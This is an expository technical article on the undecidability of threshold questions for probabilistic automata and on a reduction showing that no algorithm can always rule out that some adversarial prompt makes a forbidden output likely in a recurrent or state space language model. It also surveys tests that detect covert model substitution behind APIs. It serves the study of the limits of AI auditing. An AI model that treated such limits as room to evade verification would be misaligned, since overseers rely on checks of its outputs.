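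Other tests use prompts chosen to make differences easier to detect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most probable continuation. At low temperature, a slight change in the model can then change which token it writes. This makes monitoring an API about 30 times cheaper than with existing methods. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions in a controlled test and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in a field study of companies that resell access to models.

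All these tests can fail when the substitute is very similar to the original. In one setting, *API-TAIL* mixed in responses from the previous release of the same Qwen model, served by its developer. Even with 400 requests, the test never detected a 10% substitution, though it usually detected the same release when another company served it.

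## Why is it undecidable whether a probabilistic automaton accepts any word above a threshold?

For finite-state models that generate strings, the questions about consistency, best strings and equality are decidable. A probabilistic automaton also has finitely many states, but it takes a word as input and accepts it with some probability. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts at least one word with a probability above a given threshold.

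### How a probabilistic automaton works

The automaton is in one state at a time. It picks its first state at random from a start distribution, a row vector π. For each letter σ there is a matrix M(σ), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j when the automaton reads σ. Each row sums to one, and matrices with this property are called stochastic. A column vector f has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state. The automaton accepts a word if it is in an accepting state after the last letter, so it accepts σ₁…σₘ with probability

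π · M(σ₁) · … · M(σₘ) · f.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with two states. The automaton starts in state 1, which is also the only accepting state. When it reads a, it moves to state 1 with probability 1/3 and to state 2 with probability 2/3, whichever state it was in. When it reads b, it switches to the other state. On the word ab, the probabilities of being in states 1 and 2 are (1, 0) at the start, (1/3, 2/3) after a, and (2/3, 1/3) after b. The automaton accepts ab with probability 2/3, abb with probability 1/3, and abbb with probability 2/3.

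This automaton accepts every word with probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so its threshold question is easy to answer. Other automata can have infinitely many different acceptance probabilities.

The emptiness problem is to decide whether no word has an acceptance probability above the threshold. With rational matrices, a search will find a word with a probability above it if one exists, so the difficulty is confirming that none exists.

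Like the hidden state of a recurrent network, the vector of state probabilities has a fixed length, and its entries are exact fractions that can need more digits with every letter the automaton reads. But its update is linear, so the automaton can't run a Turing machine in this vector as a ReLU network can in its hidden state. In the proofs, the input word therefore contains a record of the computation, and the automaton only has to check it.

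Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda published the first proof in 1969. Azaria Paz reproduced it in a 1971 monograph and acknowledged them in the notes, but later authors almost always credited the theorem to Paz. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, corrects the attribution and presents the known proofs side by side.

### Storing two texts as probabilities

Nasu and Honda's proof starts from the Post correspondence problem, which is to decide whether pairs of words from a given list can be arranged in a sequence so that the first words, joined together, spell the same text as the second words.

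This problem is undecidable because a solution can encode a Turing machine's computation. The text consists of the machine's successive configurations, each showing the tape with the state written before the symbol under the head. The starting pair puts the second text one configuration ahead of the first. To catch up, the first text has to repeat the latest configuration, but the pairs that allow this also add the next configuration to the second text. For example, if the machine in state q reads c, writes e and moves right into state q′, there is a pair (qc, eq′). The first text can catch up completely only through pairs that become usable when the machine halts. A standard trick forces solutions to begin with the starting pair, so a solution exists exactly when the machine halts.

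A tiny instance is enough to follow the rest of the proof. It has two pairs:

- pair a: (1, 11)
- pair b: (101, 01)

Taking a and then b solves it, since 1 followed by 101 and 11 followed by 01 both give 1101.

Rote presents the proof in a simplified version that Volker Claus published in 1971. Its first component is an automaton with two states, 0 and 1, which starts in state 0 and accepts in state 1. Its letters are the names of the pairs. Suppose the first word of a pair has n binary digits and the value N when read as a binary number. When the automaton reads that pair's letter, it moves to state 1 with probability N/2^n if it was in state 0, and with probability (N + 1)/2^n if it was in state 1. If p was the probability of being in state 1 before, the new probability is

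(1 − p) · N/2^n + p · (N + 1)/2^n = (N + p)/2^n.

In binary, this puts the digits of the word in front of the digits of p. This is the same as pushing symbols onto a stack inside a neuron, except that the number is now a probability. The automaton can't pop the symbols, because popping would move two different distributions further apart, and no stochastic matrix can do that.

In the example, reading b takes the probability from 0 to 5/8, which is 0.101 in binary. Reading a then gives (1 + 5/8)/2 = 13/16, or 0.1101. New digits go in front of the earlier ones, so the automaton has to read the pairs of a solution from last to first. A second automaton does the same with the second words. There, reading b gives 1/4, or 0.01, and reading a then gives (3 + 1/4)/4 = 13/16.

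Let φ and ψ be the acceptance probabilities of these two automata. If every word in the list ends in 1, the two joined texts are the same exactly when φ = ψ. Words that end in 0 could make different texts give equal probabilities, because 0.1 and 0.10 are the same number. Inserting a 1 after every digit of every word ensures that every word ends in 1.

### From equality to a threshold

We now need a single automaton whose acceptance probability is highest when φ = ψ. The proof uses the identity

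½φψ + ¼(1 − φ²) + ¼(1 − ψ²) = ½ − ¼(φ − ψ)².

Each term on the left gives the acceptance probability of an automaton. The automaton for φψ runs the two small automata independently and accepts if both accept. The automaton for 1 − φ² runs two independent copies of the first small automaton and accepts unless both copies accept. The automaton for 1 − ψ² does the same with the second. The combined automaton chooses among these three at random, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. It accepts a word with the probability on the right-hand side, which is ½ if φ = ψ and lower otherwise.

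For the tiny instance, the results for words of up to two letters are:

| Word read | φ | ψ | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.4844 |
| b | 5/8 | 1/4 | 0.4648 |
| aa | 3/4 | 15/16 | 0.4912 |
| ab | 11/16 | 7/16 | 0.4844 |
| ba | 13/16 | 13/16 | 0.5 |
| bb | 45/64 | 5/16 | 0.4619 |

Only ba, the solution in reverse order, reaches ½.

Bollig uses a shorter test. A combined automaton tosses a fair coin, then runs either the first small automaton or the second with its answer reversed. It accepts with probability x = ½φ + ½(1 − ψ), which is ½ exactly when φ = ψ. Running two independent copies of the combined automaton, and accepting if the first copy accepts and the second rejects, gives an acceptance probability of x(1 − x), which reaches its maximum of ¼ only when x = ½.

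These tests show that it is undecidable whether some word *reaches* the threshold. The emptiness problem asks whether some word *exceeds* it, so the solutions' acceptance probabilities must be raised slightly without lifting any other word above the threshold. Suppose the longest word in the list has L digits, and let γ = 4^-L. After m letters, φ and ψ are multiples of 2^-Lm, so (φ − ψ)² is a multiple of γ^m. The new automaton runs the combined automaton from the first test with probability ½. This contributes ¼ − ⅛(φ − ψ)², which is ¼ for a solution and lower by at least ⅛γ^m for any other word. With probability ⅛, the new automaton starts in an extra accepting state, where it stays with probability γ at each letter and otherwise moves permanently to a rejecting state. This adds ⅛γ^m. With the remaining probability, ⅜, it rejects.

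A solution therefore has an acceptance probability slightly above ¼, and every other nonempty word has at most ¼. In the tiny instance, L = 3 and γ = 1/64, so the word ba has probability ¼ + 1/32,768 and ab has about 0.2422. A separate start state ensures that the empty word, which would trivially have φ = ψ = 0, does not count as a solution. The automaton has 15 states regardless of how many pairs the list contains. An algorithm for the emptiness problem would decide whether the pairs have a solution, and so whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts.

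The proof also shows that no algorithm can decide whether two probabilistic automata have the same acceptance probability on *at least one* nonempty word. An efficient algorithm can decide whether their probabilities match on *every* word, which is the equivalence problem, but the linear algebra behind it doesn't help to find a single word on which they match.

### A proof with a gap

Words that are not solutions can come arbitrarily close to the threshold. In the tiny instance, no string of a's is a solution, but φ and ψ both approach 1 as the string gets longer, so the first test's acceptance probability approaches ½. Allowing a tolerance makes it decidable to compare two consistent language models, and we might hope it does the same here, since a difference of 1/32,768 would hardly matter in practice.

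In 1989, Anne Condon and Richard Lipton gave a proof that no algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts any word with probability above a given threshold. They start from two-counter machines, which have finitely many internal states and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step, such a machine checks which counters are zero, changes each counter by at most one, and changes its state. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that these machines can compute everything a Turing machine can, so their halting problem is undecidable too.

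We can write a halting computation as a word. For each step, the word has as many 0's as the value of the first counter, as many 1's as the value of the second, and then the name of the state. For example, counter values of 2 and 1 in state q become 001q. An ordinary finite automaton can check the format, the first and last steps, and whether the states follow the machine's rules. But it can't check whether the counters change correctly from one step to the next, because that requires comparing blocks of unlimited length.

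A probabilistic automaton can get a tiny amount of evidence about whether two blocks have equal lengths i and j. In Rote's version, it tosses four coins:

- It tosses a red coin twice for every symbol in the first block.
- It tosses an orange coin twice for every symbol in the second block.
- It tosses a blue coin and a green coin once for every symbol in either block.

If red or orange always lands heads and neither blue nor green does, the result is "different". If blue or green always lands heads and neither red nor orange does, the result is "same". Otherwise, the result is "undecided", which is almost always the case.

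If i = j, the automaton tosses every coin 2i times, so "different" and "same" are equally likely. Suppose instead that the blocks have 10 and 22 symbols. The red coin lands heads on all 20 of its tosses with probability 2^-20. The blue and green coins each have probability 2^-32 of landing heads on all 32 of their tosses, so the probability that at least one of them does is at most 2 · 2^-32 = 2^-31. "Different" is therefore at least 2^11 = 2,048 times as likely as "same". The same bound holds whenever the lengths differ by at least 12. To detect smaller differences, the automaton also computes i − j modulo 12 and reports "different" if the result is not zero.

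The automaton makes such a comparison for every counter at every step, adjusting for counters that should rise or fall by one. It labels the whole record "correct" if every comparison gives "same", and "incorrect" if every comparison gives "different". For a genuine record, the two verdicts are equally likely. For a false one, at least one comparison is at least 2,048 times as likely to give "different" as "same", and none is more likely to give "same", so "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct".

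Both verdicts are extremely rare, so the input word has to repeat the record many times. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" verdict. It rejects after ten "incorrect" verdicts, or if the word ends before it has decided.

If the machine halts, its record is genuine, and the chance of ten "incorrect" verdicts before a single "correct" one is 1/1,024. With enough copies of the record, the automaton accepts with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every record is false, and the automaton accepts every word with probability below 0.01. We can widen this gap by waiting for more "incorrect" verdicts and replacing 12 with a larger number. For any ε > 0, we can build an automaton that either accepts some word with probability above 1 − ε or accepts every word with probability below ε. It is undecidable which of these holds.

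Even estimating the highest acceptance probability to within 0.4 is therefore impossible in general, because an algorithm that could do it would solve the halting problem. The same limit applies to planning. A word can represent a list of actions that an agent carries out without observing their results, and the word's acceptance probability is then the chance that the actions reach a goal. No algorithm can always tell whether the best plan is nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail.

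The words in this proof are extremely long. Rote estimates that a computation of m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) copies of its record, which is roughly 8 · 10^60 for ten steps.

The gap separates two kinds of automata rather than two kinds of words, so if the machine halts, a word with slightly too few copies of the record can still have an acceptance probability near ½. Michael Rabin, who introduced probabilistic automata in 1963, showed that this is hard to avoid. If no word's acceptance probability comes near the threshold, a finite automaton without randomness can recognise the set of words above it.

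### Widening a small margin

Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj showed in 2010 that the tiny margin in the correspondence proof can also become a large gap. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) gives a general version of their construction.

Suppose we want to know whether an automaton A accepts any word with probability above ½. We build a new automaton B that reads many words, grouped into rounds. B tosses a coin at the start of each round, then runs A on each word in the round. If the coin lands heads, B accepts for good if A accepts all the words. If it lands tails, B rejects for good if A rejects all of them. Otherwise B goes on to the next round, and it rejects if the input ends without a decision.

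If A accepts some word with probability 0.51, we can fill each round with 200 copies of that word. With a fair coin, B is then (0.51/0.49)^200, or about 3,000, times as likely to accept in a given round as to reject. Few rounds lead to a decision, but with enough rounds B almost certainly accepts. If A accepts no word with probability above ½, B is at least as likely to reject as to accept in every round, so it accepts no input with probability above ½. Using a coin that lands heads only with probability ε lowers this limit to ε, and longer rounds make up for the bias when A does accept some word with probability above ½.

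B needs just over twice as many states as A. Rote uses this to obtain the gap with 15 states and six letters, whereas the size of Condon and Lipton's automaton depends on the machine it checks.

### How small the hard cases are

The problem is undecidable even when the probabilities are simple. In Condon and Lipton's proof, the automaton can read a binary code and toss at most one fair coin per letter. It then has only two transition matrices, one for each letter, and all their entries are 0, ½ or 1.

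The emptiness problem is undecidable even for automata with few states if the entries can be arbitrary fractions. Mika Hirvensalo proved this in 2007 for automata with 25 states and two letters. The proof uses the correspondence problem, which Turlough Neary showed in 2015 is undecidable even with five word pairs. Neary's result lowers the number of states from 25 to 20. Rote later found a mistake in Neary's proof and repaired it by using longer words in one of the pairs.

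The problem is undecidable even when the automaton is fixed and only the start distribution varies. Rote first proved this for an automaton with 11 states and 53 letters. The word pairs encode the rules of a fixed universal Turing machine, so only the starting pair depends on the program. Every solution uses the starting pair exactly once, at one end, so we can apply its matrix in advance and use the result as the start distribution. The universal recurrent network similarly has fixed weights and takes the program in its starting hidden state.

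Rote's second paper improves most of these bounds:

| States | Letters | What varies between instances |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | matrices and start distribution |
| 7 | 4 | matrices and start distribution |
| 28 | 2 | start distribution only |
| 7 | 6 | start distribution only |

For the last of these, the paper's abstract gives five letters, but the theorem and its proof give six.

Claus proved in 1981 that the problem is decidable for automata with two states. The question is open for three to six states. If each state can have an acceptance value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1, six states are enough to make the problem undecidable. Rote suspects that smaller cases would need an entirely different proof, because six dimensions seem to be the minimum for storing two texts and testing them for equality in this way.

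Such small automata can be so hard to analyse because a single fraction can encode any amount of information. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Every string has probabilistic automatic complexity at most three*, proves that for every nonempty string, there is an automaton with at most three states that accepts it with a higher probability than any other string of the same length. The digits of the transition probabilities encode the string. If we restrict these probabilities to 0, ½ and 1, the information has to be encoded using more states instead. Limiting the number of states, letters and digits in each probability would leave only finitely many automata, so for any fixed threshold a finite table could hold all the answers.

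### Why the question is easier for generators

As Bollig describes it, a generative automaton chooses both the next letter and the next state at random, while an acceptor receives the letter and chooses only the state. The probabilities of all the strings a generative automaton can produce therefore sum to one, if it always stops eventually.

This makes its threshold question decidable, because the limit on the length of probable strings leaves only finitely many to check. De la Higuera and Oncina contrast this result with the undecidable problem for acceptors.

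Francisco Casacuberta and Colin de la Higuera proved in 2000 that the generator's question is still NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. As *Genetic Algorithm for the Weight Maximization Problem on Weighted Automata* (2020) describes, they translated the satisfiability problem into a question about generators with four letters, and the result holds even if the string's length is limited.

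A construction with two letters shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from a logical formula with n variables and k clauses, where k is at least 2 and each clause requires at least one of several variables to have a particular value. The generator picks a clause at random and writes n random bits, one for each variable, while tracking whether they satisfy the clause. It stops there if they do, and otherwise writes one more random bit before stopping.

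A string of n bits that satisfies j of the k clauses has probability (j/k) · 2^-n. A string of n + 1 bits has probability at most ½ · 2^-n. So some string has probability above ((k − 1)/k) · 2^-n exactly when some choice of values satisfies all k clauses. With three variables and four clauses, for example, the threshold is 3/32, and a string that satisfies all four clauses has probability 1/8.

The most probable string is hard to find because a string's probability is a sum over many paths through the generator. In an experiment with 464 randomly built generators, de la Higuera and Oncina found that the string with the most probable path was not the most probable string in 63% of cases. On average it ranked about ninth, and in one case 277th. Their exact algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of states and in 1/p, where p is the probability of the most probable string. This is consistent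 with NP-hardness because 1/p grows exponentially with the number of variables in the satisfiability construction.

For an acceptor, no such search can finish, because the acceptance probabilities don't share a fixed total. Bollig's two-state automaton accepts ab, abbb, abbbbb and infinitely many other words, each with probability 2/3, so checking a million words doesn't limit the probabilities of the rest. A long word can have as high an acceptance probability as a short one. Condon and Lipton's proof depends on this because it requires words that repeat the same record an enormous number of times.

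We can turn an acceptor into a generator by choosing its input at random. At each step, the generator stops with probability ½ and otherwise reads one of k letters, each equally likely. If it stops in an accepting state, it outputs the word it has read, and otherwise it adds a special mark at the end. A word of m letters with acceptance probability A then appears without the mark with probability ½ · A · (2k)^-m. For two letters and m = 100, this is below 10^-60 even if A is 1. An acceptance threshold of ½ therefore corresponds to an output threshold of ¼ · (2k)^-m, which shrinks as the word gets longer. The algorithm for generators needs a fixed threshold, so it can't decide whether the acceptor accepts any word with probability above ½.

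A prompt is supplied to a language model from outside, as an input word is to an automaton. Bollig shows that a ReLU network can track an automaton's state probabilities in its hidden state, so the problem of whether any word is accepted above a threshold also arises when we ask what a recurrent model might do after an arbitrary prompt.

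## Can we rule out that some prompt makes a forbidden output likely?

A consistent model is as easy to check after any single prompt as before it. Softmax gives every prompt a positive probability, so a consistent model stays consistent after every prompt, meaning that the probabilities of the outputs that can follow sum to one. But an attacker can choose from infinitely many prompts, and no algorithm can decide, for every consistent model, whether some prompt gives a forbidden output a probability above c.

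### Why the enumeration fails across prompts

The search for the most likely output after a single prompt stops because all outputs share a fixed total probability, but different prompts don't share a total. Suppose a model repeats whatever prompt it receives with probability 0.9. After any one prompt, only one output has a probability above ½, but the model outputs any string with probability 0.9 when that string is the prompt. So the probabilities an auditor finds for a million prompts put no limit on the probability of a forbidden output after the next one.

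If the harm is in the first token of the output, the question is still semi-decidable, because a computer can go through the prompts one by one and compare that token's exact probability with c.

If the prompts themselves had probabilities, those probabilities would again have a fixed total. For example, the prefix search can list every prompt that a consistent model would write with probability above one in a billion, and there are fewer than a billion of these at each length. If ordinary users' prompts follow a known distribution, the auditor can similarly ignore a set of prompts that users almost never send. Neither method covers an attacker, who can send a prompt that no model or ordinary user would write.

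### Two routes from the halting problem

Chen and colleagues describe their undecidability results as "upshots of the Turing-completeness" of recurrent networks. Their proofs, like those of Marzouk and de la Higuera, start from the halting problem. None of these proofs uses the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata, although it has the same form as the threshold question.

Bollig starts from the emptiness problem but studies classifiers. A recurrent classifier, such as a spam filter, reads a whole text and then outputs one score between 0 and 1. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide whether such a network gives any text a score above ½, by showing that ReLU networks can simulate every probabilistic automaton. The result also holds for scores of at least ½ and exactly ½.

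For a language model, the text is the prompt, and the score is the probability that a forbidden token comes immediately after the prompt.

The halting network of Chen and colleagues also shows that the prompt question is undecidable, without using automata. Give the forbidden token a score of 20 times the halting signal and a safe token a constant score of 10. If the Turing machine halts after T steps, the prompt a^T makes the forbidden token almost certain. If it never halts, the forbidden token is very improbable after every prompt. This network has to run an arbitrary program in its hidden state. The reduction from automata shows that the question is undecidable even for much weaker models, because the prompt can supply the computation and the network only has to check it.

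### From an automaton to a language model

The following reduction combines Bollig's approach with Rote's small automata, and is not in any of these papers. It turns a probabilistic automaton with start distribution π, matrices M(σ), accepting vector f and cutpoint λ into a language model of the kind Chen and colleagues define. The model's tokens are the automaton's letters, a separator #, a forbidden token F and a safe token G. The model can also predict the end marker, EOS.

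The automaton needs a different matrix for each letter, but a token can change only the network's bias. The network therefore computes the update for every letter at once and uses the bias to suppress all but one. It has a neuron u(σ, i) for each letter σ and state i. Let xᵢ be the sum of the neurons for state i over all letters. After each token, the network computes

u(σ, j) = ReLU(x₁ · M(σ)₁ⱼ + x₂ · M(σ)₂ⱼ + … + bias),

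where the bias is 0 if the token is σ and −1 otherwise. The sum before the bias is a probability, so it is at most 1. Subtracting 1 leaves nothing above zero, and ReLU sets the neuron to 0. Only the neurons for the letter just read stay active, and they hold the automaton's state probabilities exactly.

To start the automaton, the network begins with all neurons at 0, and the bias of the start marker loads π into the neurons of the first letter. One more neuron reads off the result:

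acc = ReLU(x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + bias),

where the bias is 0 for the separator and −1 for every other token. After a word followed by #, this neuron holds the word's acceptance probability.

Bollig's two-state automaton, which accepts ab with probability 2/3, needs four letter neurons. On the prompt ab#, they take these values:

| Token read | Neurons for a (states 1, 2) | Neurons for b (states 1, 2) | acc |
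|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| a | 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| # | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2/3 |

The separator and the tokens F and G each set all letter neurons to 0 permanently. Any prompt that isn't a word followed by a single separator therefore leaves acc at 0, so an attacker gains nothing by using it.

It remains to turn acc into a probability. Let the score of F be acc − λ and let every other token have the score 0. With two letters there are six candidates for the next token, so F has probability

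e^(acc − λ) / (e^(acc − λ) + 5).

The probability of F is above 1/6 exactly when acc is above λ. For Bollig's automaton and λ = ½, F has probability 0.191 after ab# and 0.145 after abb#. The automaton accepts abb with probability only 1/3.

Let the forbidden set be all outputs that begin with F. Some prompt gives this set a probability above 1/6 exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above λ. An algorithm for the prompt question would therefore solve the emptiness problem. The model's neurons stay in the range from 0 to 1, so its scores are bounded and the model is consistent.

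The network has one neuron for each combination of letter and state, plus one for acceptance. The 20-state, two-letter automata in Rote's first paper give networks with 41 neurons. Rote's later automata with seven states and four letters need only 29. If only the start distribution varies, seven states and six letters are enough, which gives a 43-neuron network whose weights are all fixed except the bias of the start marker. The universal network that runs Turing machines has almost 1,800 neurons.

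Svete, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, arrange neurons in the same way to simulate generative automata. They prove that the number of neurons grows with the number of states times the number of letters, and that the number of bits per neuron grows in proportion to the length of the string. Their model has to reproduce the automaton's next-token probabilities, so the output layer must divide by the total probability of the string so far, and softmax then requires the logarithm of the result. They do this exactly with special output functions. With an ordinary multi-layer output network, they can approximate any consistent automaton to within any chosen total variation distance. The prompt question is easier in this respect, because it only requires the forbidden token to become more probable as the acceptance probability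 rises.

Some questions about these networks are easy because the state probabilities change linearly with each letter. Two networks with the same letters and the same cutpoint give F the same probability after every prompt if and only if their automata assign each word the same acceptance probability, which Kiefer's algorithm decides in polynomial time. An auditor can therefore verify that a compressed copy of such a network is exactly as safe as the original, even though no algorithm can always decide whether the original is safe.

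### Almost certain or almost impossible

In the networks so far, the most harmful prompt might raise the forbidden token's probability only negligibly above the threshold. The gap property of probabilistic automata shows that the problem can be undecidable even when the difference is large. For Rote's automata with 15 states and six letters, it is undecidable whether some word is accepted with probability above 0.99 or every word is accepted with probability at most 0.01.

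To reproduce this gap in the language model, let F have the score 20 · acc, G the constant score 10, and every other token the score 0. Another neuron becomes 1 when the model has just read F or G, and adds 40 to the score of EOS, so the model almost always answers with a single token and stops. The model has 92 neurons.

Suppose the automaton accepts some word with probability at least 0.99. After this word and a separator, F has a score of at least 19.8. Its softmax weight is about 400 million, compared with about 22,000 for G and 1 for each of the eight other candidates, so the model outputs F and stops with probability above 0.9999.

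If the automaton accepts no word with probability above 0.01, the score of F is at most 0.2 after every prompt. The weight of F is then at most 1.23, compared with about 22,000 for G. The other eight candidates together have less than 0.04% of the probability, so the model rarely writes anything else before it answers. The probability that F appears anywhere in the output is below 0.0001.

With a large vocabulary, the model would often write something irrelevant in the second case. For example, 50,000 other tokens would have a combined weight of 50,000, which exceeds the weight of G. Doubling the weight on acc to 40 and the score of G to 20 raises the weight of G to about 485 million, which leaves the other tokens only about 0.01% of the probability.

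So no algorithm can always distinguish a model that gives the forbidden answer almost every time after some prompt from one that almost never gives it after any prompt. An algorithm that could estimate the forbidden answer's highest probability over all prompts to within 0.49 would be able to distinguish them, so no such algorithm exists. Requiring consistency, short answers and bounded scores doesn't help, because the model already has all three.

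### State space models

The recurrent layers of current language models differ from the ReLU network in this reduction. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, study a class closer to them. Each layer of a state space model updates its hidden state by

hₜ = gate(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ),

where xₜ is the layer's input at step t. A small ReLU network then computes the layer's output from hₜ and xₜ, and the next layer takes this output as its input. Within a layer, the new state is therefore a linear function of the old one. In a time-invariant model, the gate is the same matrix for every input. In a diagonal model it can depend on the input, but it multiplies each entry of the hidden state separately.

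Alsmann and Lange ask whether any input leads the model to accept, meaning that its final output is 1. They call this the satisfiability problem and treat it as the basic case of verification. For example, to check that a model rejects every input with a suspicious symbol, we can ask whether it accepts any input that contains one. They prove that satisfiability is undecidable, even for models that are both time-invariant and diagonal.

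Their proof starts from two-counter machines, as Condon and Lipton's does. The input is a supposed record of the machine's run, with one token for each step. The token gives the action (increase a counter, decrease it or test whether it is zero) and the state that the machine enters. Three layers check the record:

1. The first layer adds 1 for every increase and subtracts 1 for every decrease, so its hidden state contains the current values of both counters.
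2. The second layer recovers the previous state. Its ReLU network then checks that the machine's table allows the step, that no decrease has made a counter negative, and that every counter that passed a zero test really is zero. It outputs 0 for a valid step and 1 for an error.
3. The third layer adds up the errors. The model accepts if there are none and the last state is the halting state.

The second layer needs a trick because its output network sees only the current input and the hidden state. For each bit x of the state's description, the layer computes hₜ = hₜ₋₁/4 + xₜ. Subtracting xₜ leaves

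r = xₜ₋₁/4 + xₜ₋₂/16 + xₜ₋₃/64 + …

r is at most 1/12 if the previous bit was 0 and at least 1/4 if it was 1, so a ReLU network can recover the bit exactly, for example by clipping 6r − ½ to the range from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose a machine increases its first counter once, then decreases it until a zero test succeeds, and halts. The record "increase, decrease, zero test" gives the counter values 1, 0 and 0, and the model accepts it. Without the decrease, the counter is still 1 at the zero test, so the third layer counts an error and the model rejects the record. In general, the model accepts some input exactly when the machine halts.

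We can use the model's final output, which is 0 or 1, as acc in the scores for F and G. The resulting language model has the same gap as before, but its harmful prompts are much shorter. A ten-step computation needs a prompt of only ten tokens, whereas Condon and Lipton's proof needs roughly 8 · 10^60 copies of the computation's record.

The first layer can keep an exact count only if its gate is exactly 1 for the counters. In many current models, the hidden state instead decays a little at every token. This doesn't make the question decidable in general, as we can see from the Post correspondence problem, with no need for counters. A single diagonal layer can store three numbers. Two of them, φ and ψ, are the codes of the two joined texts in base 4, with the digits 1 and 3 as in a neuron that holds a stack. When the model reads a pair of words (v, w), with lengths |v| and |w|, it computes

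φ ← φ/4^|v| + code(v)

ψ ← ψ/4^|w| + code(w)

g ← g/4^L,

where L is the length of the longest word in the list and g starts at 1. If no word is empty, every gate is at most 1/4. After m pairs, φ and ψ are multiples of 4^-Lm, which is the value of g. If the texts differ, the codes therefore differ by at least g. The number

g/2 − |φ − ψ|

is positive if the texts are the same and negative if they are not, and a ReLU network can compute it. As the score of F, with all other scores at 0, it makes F more probable than the other tokens exactly when the prompt solves the correspondence problem. Any token that isn't the name of a pair can add the digit 2 to the first text and 1 to the second, so that the texts never match again. In the tiny instance with the pairs (1, 11) and (101, 01), the solution ba gives F a score of 1/8,192, while the prompt a gives it about −0.18.

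Like the network that simulates an automaton, this three-number model needs digits in proportion to the length of the prompt. Alsmann and Lange's model needs far fewer. Its counters are at most n after n steps, so they fit in about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a prompt of a million tokens. Only the latest digits matter in the second layer, and six bits are enough even if the model rounds off the rest. Satisfiability therefore remains undecidable when precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

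Models with such limited precision can't run arbitrary programs on their input. Alsmann and Lange cite a proof by Merrill and colleagues that quantised state space models recognise only languages in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Such a circuit can check the record of a computation, but it is undecidable whether a valid record exists among the infinitely many possible prompts.

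## What remains hard when precision and length are bounded?

Real hardware stores each number with a fixed number of bits, often 8, 16 or 32. A recurrent model running on it has finitely many hidden states, so all the questions discussed so far become decidable in principle. The precision has to stay fixed, because the prompt question is still undecidable for state space models if the number of bits grows even logarithmically with the input.

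### Too many states to list

With D neurons of k bits each, the hidden state has at most 2^(kD) possible values. As Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, such a network is equivalent to a finite automaton with that many states. The automaton is deterministic, meaning that each token leads from a given state to exactly one next state. In principle, all four questions can therefore be answered. The algorithms for finite-state models decide consistency and equality. The most probable string never visits the same state twice, because cutting out the loop would make it more probable. It has fewer tokens than there are states, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find it. A prompt affects the output only through the hidden state it leads to, so an auditor needs to try only one prompt for each reachable state.

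Rounding also affects softmax, which in exact arithmetic never gives a token probability zero. In 32-bit floating point, e^-104 rounds to 0, so a token whose score is 104 below the highest gets probability exactly 0. A model with fixed precision can thus make a forbidden output impossible. But if it makes the end marker impossible, the probabilities it assigns to strings may not sum to one, even though it has finitely many states.

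A network with 1,000 neurons of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible states, or about 3 · 10^4816. A computer that had checked 10^18 states per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 · 10^35. Even ten neurons give about 10^48 states. Many of these may be unreachable, but identifying them is as difficult as the original problem.

Limiting the length of prompts doesn't make it practical to list them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens.

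### Rounding and overflow change what a model can do

Some papers prove that recurrent networks can run any program, and others prove that they can do only what finite automata do. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) explain in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* that both results are correct because they assume different arithmetic. Even among fixed-width formats, what a model can recognise depends on how the hardware rounds and what happens when a number gets too large.

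In floating point, the order of operations can change the result. A 32-bit format can't represent 2^24 + 1 and rounds it to 2^24, so (1 + 2^24) − 2^24 gives 0 while 1 + (2^24 − 2^24) gives 1. Compilers and hardware sometimes reorder operations for speed, so the same weights can define different models.

Nowak and colleagues illustrate the effect of overflow with a diagonal state space model that has to decide whether a text of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Each entry z of the hidden state changes by

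z ← a·z + b,

where a and b depend on the layer's input and a is never negative.

In floating point, no such model can do this for texts of every length. Multiplying by a, adding b and rounding all preserve order, so a larger z never ends up below a smaller one. Suppose the model reads a string of 1s. If the first update raises z, no later update can lower it, and since z has only finitely many possible values, it eventually stops changing. The same holds if the first update lowers z. Once the first layer has settled, the second receives a constant input and settles too, and so on through all the layers. The model's answer then stays the same, although the correct answer changes with every 1.

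With unsigned 4-bit integers, which run from 0 to 15 and wrap around so that 15 + 1 gives 0, one entry is enough to track whether the number of 1s in the text is even. If z starts at 15, a stays at 1, and each 1 in the text adds 8, then the first 1 takes z from 15 to 7, since 23 − 16 = 7, and the second takes it back to 15. So z is 15 exactly when the number of 1s so far is even. An earlier theorem by Sarrof and colleagues ruled this out for all finite-precision models with non-negative multipliers. The theorem therefore holds for floating point but not for integers that wrap around.

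The abstract of the 2026 paper overstates the result by saying that unsigned integers allow counting with every even modulus. A corollary in the paper excludes every modulus that isn't a power of two, so unsigned-integer models can't tell whether the number of 1s is divisible by 6. Floating-point models can also handle the even-or-odd task if a is allowed to be negative, because multiplying by −1 switches z between 1 and −1.

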